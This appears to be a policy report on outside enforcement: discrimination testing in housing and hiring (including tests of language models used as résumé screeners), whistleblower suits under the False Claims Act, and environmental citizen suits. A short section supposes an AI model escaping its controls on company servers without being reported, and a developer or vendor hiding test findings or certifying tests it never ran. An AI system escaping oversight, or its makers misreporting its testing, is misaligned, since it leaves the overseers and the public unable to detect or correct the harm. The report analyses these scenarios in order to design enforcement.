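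Researchers who study hiring send employers complete fictitious résumés. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) reports on one such experiment with 9,220 job openings. Ethics boards at two universities ruled that it did not count as research on human subjects, and the researchers agreed to keep the employers anonymous. A study that keeps employers anonymous can measure discrimination, but it can't lead to a complaint against any employer that discriminated.

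Critics also object that the tests cover the wrong landlords, because national studies start from advertisements and some landlords don't advertise. Freiberg and Squires describe a landlord with hundreds of apartments in a mostly white part of the Bronx who found new tenants through existing ones. His manager told a white tester, "if you run ads, you get all kinds of things". Other agents first told both testers that someone had already applied for the only apartment, which a standard test with one visit would have recorded as equal treatment. When the testers came back with their spouses, the agents found several apartments for the white couple and none for the Black couple.

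Pitingolo and Ross answered part of this by reweighting the 2012 tests to match the neighbourhoods where homes had actually changed hands. The net gap in homes Black renters heard about moved only from 9.0 to 9.4 points, while the gap in homes they got to inspect shrank from 2.8 points to 1.2 and was no longer statistically significant. They acknowledge that reweighting can't account for landlords who avoid advertising. Enforcement tests have the opposite bias because groups choose targets they already suspect, so a high rate of discrimination in those tests doesn't show how common it is in the market as a whole.

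The hardest criticism to answer is that testers usually know what the test is for. Testers who expect to be snubbed may act a little differently or remember the visit differently. Hiding the purpose doesn't work well, because recruits can see who else is in the training room and will guess, so organisers rely instead on scripts and on forms that each tester fills in alone. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued in 1993 that traits on which testers hadn't been matched could seriously bias the results in either direction, while Yinger thought this unlikely. In the 2000 national study, adjusting for some testers' real income and education changed the results very little, but that adjustment couldn't cover traits nobody recorded.

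An e-mail test avoids the problem because it uses no testers. The organisers write several versions of a message and randomly assign a name to each, so differences in manner or expectation cannot affect the answer. However, they see only the first reply.

### What tests cost and what comes of them

In-person testing is expensive, according to Oh and Yinger, because it takes staff to hire, train, send out and debrief testers, and managers to oversee the work. The price of a test depends on the market and the script. In an invented but plausible budget, two testers each spend six hours on a test at $25 an hour and a coordinator spends ten hours at $40, for a total of $700. Three tests of one suspect landlord would cost $2,100, which a small group can afford. The 400 tests needed for a convincing estimate of discrimination across a whole market would cost $280,000.

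Local governments buy far fewer than that. In Virginia, Prince William County's *Fair Housing* page lists 60 rental tests in its 2025 report and 65 the year before. Neighbouring Fairfax County paid a private group for 122 tests between June 2019 and March 2021, divided by type of discrimination (race, national origin or disability) and type of transaction (rental, loan or sale). At the 2012 rates, 60 tests would be too few to distinguish the national gap from chance, but they could still expose a landlord who turns people away outright.

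It is harder to find out how often tests lead to a result. *Study of the Fair Housing Initiatives Program* (Temkin, McCracken and Liban, 2011) examined the groups that HUD funded from 1987 to 2006. Complaints that a funded group had joined were much more likely than others to end in a settlement or a finding of reasonable cause to believe discrimination had occurred. Almost all the testing evidence that HUD and state agencies received came with those complaints. In its budget request for 2012, HUD said the funded groups' cases were seven times as likely as others to end in a settlement or such a finding.

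Testing doesn't fully explain that high success rate. The groups drop weak cases before they file, a practice HUD noted with approval in a passage that the Massachusetts Fair Housing Center (2025) later quoted in its suit against the department. Good screening raises the success rate regardless of what the tests add. The study also relied mainly on interviews with the groups. And a funder can't tell from the success rate of filed complaints how many tests it takes to produce one.

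Some cases rest entirely on tests. In 2015 the Fair Housing Justice Center sued M&T Bank after sending testers to ask about mortgages. Freiberg and Squires call it the first federal suit against a major bank under the Fair Housing Act to rely on testing evidence alone.

### The Harbor Group case

Elizabeth Richardson, a Black woman with a federal housing voucher, tried to rent an apartment in Wheeling, outside Chicago. The automated leasing assistant on the management company's website replied that the company would not accept her voucher. She complained to Open Communities, a fair housing group in Evanston, which spent more than six months checking the company's other properties. The group sued Harbor Group, the software supplier PERQ and others in September 2023, and announced the case in *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023).

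Illinois forbids landlords to reject people because of where their rent money comes from, but the federal Fair Housing Act doesn't mention vouchers. Open Communities therefore argued disparate impact, since 78 percent of voucher holders in Illinois are Black. The complaint also accused the companies of using the software "intentionally" to announce a blanket refusal of vouchers (*Open Communities lawsuit alleges racial income based housing discrimination*, The Daily Northwestern, 2023).

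The parties settled in four months. Open Communities (2024) said its investigation had covered more than 100 properties and that it would monitor the companies for two years. Harbor agreed not to turn applicants away solely because they hold vouchers, and to report its voucher applications and denials in eight states, according to Evanston Now's *Fair housing group wins voucher discrimination settlement*. PERQ promised not to supply any client with leasing assistants that break the Fair Housing Act by automatically denying voucher holders. The companies admitted nothing, and the money terms are confidential. Since no judge ruled on the claim, the case sets no precedent for other landlords.

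One tester posing as a voucher holder was enough at each property, with no matched pair, because the software stated the policy in writing to anyone who asked. Testers use the same method with human agents. In Boston, Housing Rights Initiative had testers ask landlords and brokers whether they took vouchers, then sued those who refused. Universal Hub reports that an earlier round of tests there, by Suffolk University Law School, found voucher discrimination in 86 percent of cases.

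Software made the Harbor investigation easier in one respect. Human agents vary from one office to the next, but a leasing assistant with the same settings gives much the same answer everywhere, so each additional property investigated helped show that the refusals were company policy. A change to the software can also fix the problem at every property at once. The outright refusals were easy to detect, but if the assistant had answered voucher holders more slowly or offered them fewer viewings, only matched inquiries would have shown it. The investigation began only because Richardson knew why the company had turned her away and complained.

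### Matched applications to language models

Employers increasingly use language models to screen résumés, and testers can check a model for discrimination by changing the name on a résumé and running the model again. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models this way in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, all released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real entry-level job postings and wrote four pairs of fictitious candidates for each, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The candidates in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to giving a candidate a phone screen.

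GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, chose white-named candidates 2.12 percentage points more often. That is slightly more than the 1.6 points that the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters found when they sent some 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. None of the later models significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points.

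The table shows three of the models alongside the housing figures from 2012. The outcomes differ, so only the pattern within each row is worth comparing.

| Who decided | White tester or name did better | Black tester or name did better | Net gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental agents, 2012 | 27.5% | 18.5% | +9.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.97% | 1.84% | +2.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.08% | 9.09% | −3.01 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.80% | 1.47% | −0.67 |

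In housing tests, the net measure cancels out differences caused by luck. Luck plays very little part in the results from Gao and colleagues, who set the models to give their most likely answer every time. When only one candidate in a pair got a yes, the name almost certainly made the difference, although the cause may have been that particular name and not the race it suggests. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in about one pair in seven, and Gemma-4-31B in one pair in 44. A model could therefore have no net gap and still reject many people because of their names. Civil rights law protects individuals as well as groups, so the gross figures deserve more attention here than in housing studies.

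Earlier experiments mostly found bias in the familiar direction. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) reviews several of them, including a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan in which language models that rank résumés reproduced many of the older gender and race gaps. Different models, prompts and tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Results also go out of date quickly. In OpenAI's models, the race gap went from 2.12 points in favour of white names in 2023 to 0.61 in favour of Black names in 2024, and had vanished by March 2026. A group suing over a screening tool has to show what the tool did when it rejected people, which may have been several versions ago.

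The larger gap in this evidence is that Gao and colleagues questioned the models directly, not the commercial screening products built on them. These products add their own instructions and a scoring system, and each employer can adjust the settings. Outsiders normally don't know which model a product uses. Testing one means applying for real jobs. The tester sees only an interview offer or a rejection, and a person may have made that decision.

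If an employer's software had exactly the bias of GPT-3.5-turbo, a group would also need to send that employer nearly 600 matched pairs of applications to have an even chance of a statistically clear result, and the employer would probably notice. Someone who can query the model directly can run all 48,048 applications for about $24, assuming 500 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per application and $1 per million tokens. Access to the system therefore matters far more than money. A company's own auditor, such as the one New York City requires for hiring tools, can use real applicants' records instead of sending fake applications.

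### Violations that outsiders cannot trigger

Paired testing works when an outsider can make the system take a decision and see the result. This is possible, at least in part, with leasing assistants, chatbots that answer questions about loans, and job application sites. Outsiders can also run some checks on released frontier models this way, since anyone with an account can try dangerous requests and compare the answers with the developer's public promises.

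Most duties in the frontier safety laws concern events inside the company. For example, a developer might find in testing that a new model gives useful help with a biological weapon, add a filter and leave the finding out of its public report. Outsiders who question the released model will meet the filter, but they can't learn that the test took place. If a model escapes its controls on the company's own servers and the company doesn't report it, there may be nothing outside the company to find. Outsiders also can't question a model that the developer uses only internally.

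More testers would not help with any of these, because the evidence is in internal records and in what employees saw. Enforcement therefore depends on an auditor with access, a court order to hand over documents, or an employee willing to talk. Courts usually order disclosure only after someone has filed a plausible case, and the first facts for that case would normally have to come from an employee.

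## Enforcement statistics: whistleblower fraud suits under the False Claims Act

An employee who reports that a company skipped a safety test usually risks their career. If the company billed the federal government for the work, the False Claims Act lets the employee sue and keep a share of what the company pays. Whistleblowers have filed more than 18,000 of these qui tam suits since Congress strengthened the Act in 1986, and the Justice Department publishes the amounts recovered each year.

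### From a sealed complaint to a payment

Suppose an engineer learns that a software company billed a federal agency for security tests that nobody ran. Whistleblowers who sue under the False Claims Act, called relators, can't represent themselves, so the engineer first has to persuade a lawyer to take the case, usually for a share of the award. The lawyer files the complaint under seal, so only the court and the government know about it.

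The Justice Department has sixty days to investigate, and judges often extend the deadline. If it declines to join, the whistleblower can continue alone for a larger share of the money recovered. When Congress set this larger share, supporters wanted whistleblowers to have a reason to continue if a politicised department refused to act, as Engstrom (2013) recounts in *Empirical Analysis of DOJ Oversight of Qui Tam Litigation*.

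A relator need not be an employee or even, as the Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam* points out, a victim of the fraud, so a civil society group can also file. But only the first relator to sue over a fraud may proceed. Courts also normally dismiss suits based on facts that the press or a federal report has already made public, unless the relator has independent knowledge that adds something important. A group that catches a vendor lying to a federal agency should therefore file before it publishes.

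If the suit succeeds, the company owes triple damages plus a penalty for each false claim. On a loss of $4 million, the damages alone come to $12 million. A relator with a 20 percent share gets $2.4 million, and the Treasury keeps $9.6 million, more than twice what it lost. Because the relator's award comes from what the defendant pays, Congress can't stop relators by cutting a grant programme, as it could with a group that depends on public money.

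The government still has to investigate each complaint. *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) estimates that federal agencies and courts spent at most $108.5 million on health care whistleblower suits in 2018, when such suits brought in about $2 billion. If the Justice Department lost its fraud lawyers, it would save some of the $108.5 million but would probably take longer to decide which cases to join.

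### The record year of 2025

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, whistleblowers filed 1,297 suits, up from 980 the year before. The Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics* puts that year's settlements and judgments at more than $6.8 billion, the most ever, and more than $5.3 billion of that came from whistleblower (qui tam) suits. Suits that the department had declined to join accounted for almost $2.3 billion.

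| Fiscal year | New qui tam suits | Qui tam settlements and judgments | Part from declined suits | Awards to relators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 31 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 1995 | 269 | $241 million | $2 million | $46 million |
| 2005 | 407 | $1.16 billion | $7 million | $171 million |
| 2015 | 639 | $2.42 billion | $517 million | $485 million |
| 2022 | 660 | $2.01 billion | $1.20 billion | $500 million |
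| 2024 | 980 | $2.63 billion | $312 million | $479 million |
| 2025 | 1,297 | $5.34 billion | $2.29 billion | $330 million |

The government may never collect much of the 2025 total. It includes judgments of about $1.6 billion against Janssen, a drug company owned by Johnson & Johnson, and about $290 million against CVS Caremark. Relators won both at trial after the department had declined to join. TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, written for an association that supports whistleblowers and their lawyers, acknowledges that both cases were on appeal and had not yet returned any money to the government. Figures for verdicts under appeal in Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Announces Highest-Ever Annual False Claims Act Recoveries* (2026) imply that a third judgment, for $949 million against the pharmacy company Omnicare and its parent CVS, was also on appeal.

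Without these three judgments, the year's total falls to about $4 billion, less than in 2012, 2014, 2016 or 2021, and the sum from declined suits falls to about $400 million. Relators received about 6 percent of the qui tam total in 2025, down from 18 percent the year before, because the department pays them only out of money it has collected. Morgan Lewis, which defends companies in these cases, adds that disputes over relators' shares and settlements reaching well beyond the relator's own claims may also have lowered the figure.

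The timing of settlements can also make yearly totals misleading. Engstrom found that recoveries jump between July and September, just before the fiscal year closes and the department announces its annual result. This suggests that officials hurry to finish settlements in time to count them.

The growth in new suits owes a lot to outsiders who search public data for signs of fraud. Of the 317 additional suits in 2025, 221 concerned neither health care nor defence. The law firm Wiley's *Key Takeaways from DOJ's FY 2025 False Claims Act Report* (2026) attributes part of the increase to searches of public pandemic loan records for suspicious borrowers. According to TAF Coalition, the Justice Department seems to think that "data miners" using AI are driving the rise, and it has invited more such cases. Outsiders can therefore file many suits as relators when violations leave traces in public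 data. The government published the names of pandemic borrowers, but it has no comparable public record of how AI vendors tested their products.

### Where the money comes from

Health care dominates the Act's results, as the department's breakdown by the agency that lost the money shows.

| Agency defrauded | Qui tam suits since 1986 | Qui tam recoveries since 1986 | New suits, 2025 | Recoveries, 2025 |
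|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 10,487 | $46.7 billion | 458 | $4.50 billion |
| Defense | 1,883 | $4.8 billion | 41 | $0.53 billion |
| All others | 5,883 | $9.4 billion | 798 | $0.31 billion |

Health care suits make up 57 percent of all filings and 77 percent of the money recovered. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people, pays a huge number of similar bills on the provider's word, so a false billing practice can cause large losses before anyone notices. Each bill is also a separate claim with its own penalty, while an agency that buys AI software may receive only a few dozen invoices. Suits over AI would mostly fall into the lower two rows, where the average recovery per suit filed has been roughly a third to a little over half of the health care figure.

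### Most suits recover nothing

Leder-Luis obtained records of 5,967 whistleblower suits filed from 1986 to 2012 that had ended by 2018. Of these, 32 percent produced any money. The Justice Department joined 27.5 percent of the suits, and 92 percent of those succeeded. These figures imply a success rate of just under 10 percent for the rest. Engstrom found almost the same split in about 4,000 unsealed suits filed between 1986 and 2011.

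Half of the successful relators received less than $229,000, although a few very large cases pulled the average up to almost $3 million. The median suit lasted 920 days, or about two and a half years, so the money reported for 2025 comes mostly from suits filed years earlier. Most of the record number of new suits won't produce a result before 2027 or 2028.

Defence lawyers and some judges take the gap in success rates as proof that the suits the Justice Department declines to join are weak. Relators' lawyers attribute the gap to the department's advantages in litigation. Its lawyers can ask the defrauded agency directly for documents and witnesses, while a relator suing alone has to request them through the court. The government can also bar a company from federal contracts, and that threat pushes many defendants to settle.

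In Leder-Luis's data, the Justice Department joins about 28 of every 100 suits and wins 25 of them, and relators win about seven of the other 72. If the department stopped joining suits, the effect would depend on why the suits it joins succeed so often. If its help wins them, 100 suits would produce nine or ten recoveries instead of 32. If it only picks the strongest cases, nearly all 32 recoveries would survive.

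Engstrom's evidence falls between these extremes, suggesting that the department can tell strong cases from weak ones but that other factors also influence its choices. Stanford Law School quotes Engstrom as finding that the department was less likely to join suits against Fortune 100 companies or leading defence contractors, and more likely to join suits brought by experienced law firms, which need its help least. Engstrom suggests that the tiered reward may be the reason, since the Treasury keeps a smaller share of the winnings when the department leaves a strong case to its relator. The larger reward that encourages relators to continue without the department may therefore also encourage the department to join cases that could succeed without it.

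Engstrom found little support for critics' accusation that the administration of George W. Bush protected contractors in the Iraq war, since the Justice Department's rate of joining defence suits peaked at 43 percent in 2004, during Bush's presidency. But these data end in 2011 and leave out about 3,000 suits that were still sealed. Engstrom also found little use of the department's power to dismiss suits, which it had exercised in none of 460 randomly chosen cases.

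Relators have done better on their own since then. By the department's table, suits the government declined to join supplied less than 4 percent of qui tam money through 2011 and about 14 percent from 2012 to 2025, even without the Janssen and CVS Caremark verdicts. Bigger and more experienced law firms may explain part of the increase, but a few large wins account for much of it. The share was 60 percent in 2022 and 12 percent in 2024.

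In Engstrom's sample, relators dropped about 60 percent of the suits the government declined to join, without litigating further. *Harnessing the Private Attorney General* (Engstrom 2012) found that repeat relators win less often than first-timers but recover much more when they win. That is somewhat encouraging for a civil society group that wants to specialise in these suits, though the group would need enough money to last through the losses.

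### Deterrence in Medicare

Recoveries measure past fraud, so to find out whether suits also prevent fraud, Leder-Luis looked at Medicare spending after some of the largest successful ones. The paper groups suits with similar allegations into four cases, which cover hundreds of defendants and about 7 percent of the money from health care whistleblower settlements.

It is hard to estimate what Medicare would have spent if nobody had sued. For three of the cases, Leder-Luis compared monthly spending on the disputed type of care with a blend of spending on other types of care whose costs had climbed in a similar way. Some had climbed earlier or later, so the method shifts their spending curves in time until they line up, then blends them to match the disputed care as closely as possible before the first suit. The gap between the blend and actual spending over the next five years is the estimate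 of what the suits prevented. For the fourth case, on unnecessary hospital admissions, Leder-Luis used hospitals in states with no defendants as the comparison. Where doctors switched patients to another treatment, the paper subtracts the extra cost of that treatment from the estimated savings.

| Alleged fraud | Settlements | Net Medicare spending avoided in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals inflating extra payments for very costly patients | $923 million | $17.5 billion |
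| Promoting Botox for unapproved uses | $600 million | None (spending rose by $42 million) |
| Keeping patients in hospital after a simple spine procedure | $214 million | $281 million |
| Admitting patients who didn't need a hospital bed | $172 million | $1.2 billion |
| Total | $1.9 billion | $18.9 billion |

On these figures, each dollar of settlement was associated with nearly ten dollars of avoided spending. Almost all of the savings came from the first case. The other three saved about $1.5 billion on settlements of just under $1 billion. The Botox settlement had nothing left to deter, because the drug regulator approved Botox for migraine about two months later.

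The first case is the hardest to interpret. Medicare was paying hospitals more than $500 million a month for unusually costly patients when the first suit was filed in November 2002, and payments then fell by more than half. The comparison assumes that they would otherwise have kept growing. If these payments and the spending in the other cases had instead stayed level, the total saving would be $5.6 billion, still almost three times the settlements. Another version of the method gives $27.6 billion. But early in those five years Medicare also replaced the formula that hospitals had exploited, and the comparison can't separate the effect of that change from the effect of the suits. Quite possibly both were needed, since the suits exposed the scheme and the new formula closed the loophole.

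Leder-Luis chose among the largest successful cases because they could be matched to Medicare's billing records, so the results don't describe the typical suit, which fails. The paper also doesn't estimate how much fraud the government would have caught without the Act. On the other hand, it doesn't count companies that behaved better because they saw others sued over a different kind of fraud. There is good evidence that large suits can change how an industry bills the government, but the paper's figures can't be applied to AI, where nobody keeps a monthly record of misstated tests.

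### False statements about AI testing

Cybersecurity cases would most resemble a suit over AI testing. In October 2021 the Justice Department announced an initiative to use the Act against contractors that lied about their cybersecurity. Mayer Brown (2026) counts fifteen settlements since then, more than half of them in fiscal year 2025. The department no longer uses the initiative's name, but the cases have continued under a new administration.

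According to the Department of Justice's fact sheet *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments*, nine cybersecurity settlements brought in just over $52 million in 2025. Because the companies settled, no court ruled on whether they were liable. Health Net Federal Services, which ran health benefits for military families, and its parent paid $11.2 million over allegations that Health Net had falsely certified its compliance and ignored auditors' warnings. Illumina paid $9.8 million over claims that it had sold federal agencies gene-sequencing systems with security flaws while stating that the software met security standards. The defence contractor MORSECORP paid $4.6 million. It had given the government an inaccurate score for its security controls and did not correct it promptly after a consultant pointed out the error.

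These cases are about what the companies told the government, and the fact sheet describes no break-in. A whistleblower suing over AI might likewise not have to wait for an accident. The fact sheet also includes a case about testing, in which DRI Relays paid $15.7 million after billing for military-grade electrical parts that had not passed the required tests. The company's parent reported the problem, so no whistleblower was needed.

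Suppose a vendor sells a federal agency a tool for screening job applicants, under a contract that requires a bias test on every new version. The vendor reuses last year's result, certifies that it ran the test and sends its invoices. An employee with the test logs and the certificate would have a strong case. A civil rights group that sent the tool matched résumés might show that it treats Black applicants worse, but that wouldn't prove the vendor had lied. The vendor is liable under the Act only if it knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

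The contract's wording would matter a lot. Cybersecurity contracts list specific controls and call for a numerical score, so a false statement is fairly easy to identify. A company's statement that it ran a named test on a particular version of a model, with a particular result, can likewise be checked against its files, but a promise that the model is "safe" or "fair" is too vague to be clearly false.

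An agency that has lost interest in a requirement can weaken these suits without any change to the Act. For example, it can leave the bias test out of the next contract, or keep paying after it learns that the vendor skipped the test. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that a false statement must matter to the government's decision to pay, and that an agency's continued payment in full despite knowing of the violation is strong evidence that the statement didn't matter. Critics of the department told Engstrom that some agencies resist suits that would expose their own lax oversight, and the department rarely pursues a civil case without the support of the agency involved. Several of the biggest sellers of AI to the government, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet, are Fortune 100 companies, and the department was less likely to join suits against companies in that group.

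The Department of Justice said in *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* that the 401 investigations the government opened that year included matters tied to the current administration's policies. Morgan Lewis expects more suits over diversity programmes, some of them from partisan relators who care more about changing how institutions behave than about the reward. A contractor that adjusted a hiring model to narrow a racial gap might be accused of illegal discrimination in such a suit.

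The reward may not be enough to persuade AI employees to sue either. The nine cybersecurity settlements averaged about $5.8 million, so a relator with a 20 percent share would receive roughly $1.2 million. With an even chance of success, the expected reward is about $580,000, slightly less than the $600,000 in career losses that the engineer in the earlier invented example could expect. The reward could be smaller still when a developer sells cheaply to win customers. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's access to their models for $1 in 2025. Triple damages on a $1 loss would be $3, so a relator would have to rely on the penalties for each claim or on other harm to the agency.

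None of the example cases in the department's fact sheet for 2025 concerns false statements about an AI system. Morgan Lewis wrote in January 2026 that it expected AI to feature in allegations "in coming years", particularly in health care. Relators may already have filed AI-related suits that are still under seal.

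## Enforcement statistics: citizen suits under environmental law

Whereas the False Claims Act lets outsiders sue only over false claims on public money, environmental law lets people affected by a factory's pollution sue when the factory breaks its permit. Congress included this right in the Clean Air Act of 1970 and the Clean Water Act of 1972 because members doubted that the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would have the means or the will to enforce the law alone.

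### From a letter to a penalty

A group must notify the polluter, EPA and the state sixty days before suing, which gives the polluter time to fix the problem and the government time to bring its own case. If an agency is already diligently prosecuting the violation, the group cannot bring its own suit, but it can still ask to join the government's case in federal court.

This bar prevents duplicate cases, but it also lets a sympathetic regulator protect a company by opening a mild case against it, since courts usually presume that an agency is being diligent. According to Duane Morris' *EPA's "Compliance First" Directive Creates Pathway for Preemption of Citizen Suits*, a recent EPA memorandum creates such an opening. In February 2026 EPA also proposed that groups send it their notices electronically, through one central office (Beveridge & Diamond, *EPA Proposes "Prior Notice" Rule to Require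 Electronic Submission of Citizen Suit*, 2026). This should help the agency act before a suit begins, according to Morgan Lewis' *EPA Proposes New Citizen Suit Notice Requirements* (2026). Acting earlier could speed up the clean-up, or it could protect the polluter from the suit sooner.

Clean Water Act plaintiffs must also allege that the violation is continuing or likely to recur, so a company that repairs its plant during the sixty-day notice period may avoid a suit. Since 1990 the Clean Air Act has allowed suits over past violations if the company repeated them.

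If the group wins, the court can order the polluter to stop and impose penalties of more than $60,000 a day for each violation. The group recovers only its legal costs. Gardner (2025) recounts in *Organized Interests in Private Enforcement* that supporters of the Clean Water Act wanted plaintiffs to keep a share of the penalties, as relators do, but Congress left that out. Some settlements, though, make the polluter pay for environmental projects, which the group may oversee.

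### Proof from the polluter's own reports

A Clean Water Act permit limits how much of each pollutant a plant may discharge. The plant must measure its own discharge on a fixed schedule and file the results. *Citizen suit enforcement* explains that the permits and reports are both public, and that courts came to accept the reports as prima facie evidence, which proves a violation unless the company can rebut it.

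If a permit limits a metal-plating plant to a monthly average of 2 milligrams of zinc per litre and the plant reports 3.1 for March, a volunteer for an environmental group can find the violation by comparing the two numbers. The group doesn't have to show that the company knew about the excess or that any fish died. Some courts count a breach of a monthly average as a violation on every day of the month. In those courts, the maximum penalty for March would be more than $1.8 million, though judges usually impose far less. Knowingly reporting a false number is a crime.

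The Clean Air Act grants much the same right to sue, but far fewer suits against polluters use it. In court filings from 2001 to 2016, Adelman and Reilly-Diakun (2021), in *Environmental Citizen Suits and the Inequities of Races to the Top*, found 784 citizen suits against polluters under the Clean Water Act, 320 under the main hazardous waste law and 148 under the Clean Air Act. Large industrial sites may have to meet several overlapping sets of air rules, and most states have few such sites. In 1990 Congress added new monitoring to the Clean Air Act and let courts put some penalties towards clean-up projects, but Gardner cites an earlier study that found no discernible increase in suits afterwards. The extra data did little to increase suits while the rules themselves remained hard to apply.

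### Who sues, and where

Plaintiffs brought about 80 citizen suits a year against polluters under the three statutes combined. Federal agencies issued about 2,500 enforcement orders a year under the main pollution laws, or roughly 30 for every citizen suit.

Adelman and Reilly-Diakun estimate that only 18 percent of environmental citizen suits are ordinary enforcement cases against polluters. The great majority challenge the federal government's own decisions. Such a suit can make an agency meet a legal deadline or redo a flawed permit, but it generally can't make the agency prosecute a polluter, because courts leave that choice to officials. If officials decline, a group that wants the polluter punished has to bring the case itself.

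Few groups bring citizen suits against polluters. In a national sample of these suits, California and Washington State accounted for 40 percent. The California Sportfishing Protection Alliance filed 40 percent of the Californian cases, and two other groups filed three-quarters of those in Washington. Together, the three groups filed about a fifth of the national sample. In an earlier study, which Adelman and Reilly-Diakun summarise, the lawyer Mark Ryan found 567 Clean Water Act suits against non-federal defendants from 2007 to 2016, including 219 in California, one in New Jersey and none in Michigan.

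Differences in the amount of industry don't explain the pattern. EPA's database lists about 57,000 facilities with pollution permits in Texas and fewer than 12,000 in Washington. Washington had 148 federal pollution cases of all kinds over the sixteen years, while Texas was outside the top fifteen states, the lowest of which had 24. In Adelman and Reilly-Diakun's regression, the strongest predictor of the number of cases in a state was its number of environmental organisations, followed by whether it belonged to the Ninth Circuit, the western federal appeals court that environmental groups regard as friendly. How vigorously officials enforced the law made no detectable difference. If the suits made up for weak official enforcement, there should have been more of them where officials did less.

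The regression covers all pollution cases, including those against the government, so it is only indirect evidence about suits against polluters. However, the smaller sample of those suits shows the same geographic pattern. In *No Accounting for Accountability?*, Reddy (2022) calls the study a cogent analysis of a debate that usually lacks data, although Reddy's law firm, Beveridge & Diamond, defends companies in these cases.

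Gardner studied the notices of intent to sue that groups sent under the Clean Water Act between 2003 and 2012. More than a third came from organisations that sent at least fifty over the decade. Of the 2,907 notices in the main analysis, 1,108 led to a court case. That implies about 110 suits a year, twice as many as Adelman and Reilly-Diakun found under the act, perhaps because several notices can lead to one case. Even the higher figure is far below the government's total.

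Critics say that this small circle of plaintiffs sues for the legal fees. National Law Review's *A Cottage Industry* (2026) describes California's industrial stormwater cases as a "recurring, fee-driven litigation model" run by a few groups and even fewer law firms. Plaintiffs do bring cases because they are easy to prove, and some of these probably concern paperwork more than pollution. But Adelman and Reilly-Diakun found that expected fee awards did not significantly predict where people filed pollution cases, and that environmental groups won more often than other kinds of plaintiff. Their figures on fees and wins come mainly from suits against the government, so they can't show whether fees drive the stormwater cases.

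The evidence is better on whether outsiders choose worse priorities than officials. Under the Endangered Species Act, groups can petition the government to protect a species and sue if it misses the deadline for an answer. The Government Accountability Office found in 2017 that these suits had made the Fish and Wildlife Service postpone other duties. But Eric Biber and Berry Brosi found in 2010 that the species in citizens' petitions and suits were, on average, in more danger than those the service picked, and more likely to conflict with development. Under that law, at least, plaintiffs sought protections that officials had political reasons to avoid.

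### Whether private suits displace public enforcement

If officials enforce less once a private group has sued, each suit adds less enforcement than it seems to. Any such drop is hard to measure because groups tend to sue the worst polluters, which regulators pursue anyway. A simple comparison would show suits and public enforcement rising together even if suits made officials do less.

Langpap and Shimshack (2010), in *Private citizen suits and public enforcement*, tried to isolate the effect of private suits on regulators. They used instruments, in this case features of the courts that make private suits more or less likely but shouldn't otherwise affect what regulators do. Differences in public enforcement that follow those features can then be attributed to the private suits. Their data covered 54 Clean Water Act suits against public sewage treatment works. They found that private suits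 led regulators to monitor more but impose significantly fewer sanctions.

That combination makes sense because the regulator learns from the notice where to look, and the suit gives it a reason to leave the punishment to someone else. An earlier theoretical paper, *Pollution abatement with limited enforcement power and citizen suits* (Langpap, 2007), concluded that a regulator with limited power would use all of it when the expected penalty from a private suit was low, and would rely more on private suits as that penalty rose.

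The finding needs some caution because it rests on only 54 cases, and a city's sewage works is an unusual defendant, since a state agency may be reluctant to fine another public body. The method also assumes that the character of the local courts doesn't affect regulators directly, although regulators sometimes need the same courts. And the study measured the effect of private suits while an agency was still at work. If the agency has already stopped imposing sanctions for political reasons, a private suit can't displace them, so its full effect should be additional.

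Gardner's results suggest that groups respond to gaps in federal enforcement more by sending notices than by suing. In states with many environmental groups, people were somewhat more likely to send notices where EPA had identified fewer violations. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points, compared with a 4.4 percent yearly chance that anyone would send a notice in a given county. But experienced groups were much more likely to follow a notice with a suit in states where EPA was imposing more penalties, while people who sent a single notice showed no such difference. Gardner's explanation is that a notice requires little, while a suit needs evidence, which federal investigators often supply. Alternatively, EPA and the groups may both have been responding to serious pollution. If Gardner is right, a cut in federal enforcement would leave the most capable plaintiffs with fewer strong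 cases.

### When federal enforcement fell

The early 1980s are the best example of private plaintiffs stepping in when government enforcement fell. EPA referred 184 cases to the Justice Department in 1979 but only 47 in 1982, under President Reagan. According to figures that Adelman and Reilly-Diakun quote, groups sent 6 notices of intent to sue in 1981 and 178 in 1984. Referrals had already recovered to 199 by 1983, but notices kept rising, to between 200 and 300 a year in the early 1990s. The drop in federal enforcement seems to have persuaded groups to build legal teams, which took a couple of years to get going and kept working after enforcement recovered.

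Nothing similar appears in later data. Total federal environmental cases stayed within about 15 percent of 350 a year from 2001 to 2016, under both George W. Bush and Barack Obama. In *Reevaluating Citizen Suits in Theory and Practice*, Adelman and Glicksman (2020) studied fifteen years of suits under two conservation laws and likewise found little evidence that the suits make up for lax or hostile administrations.

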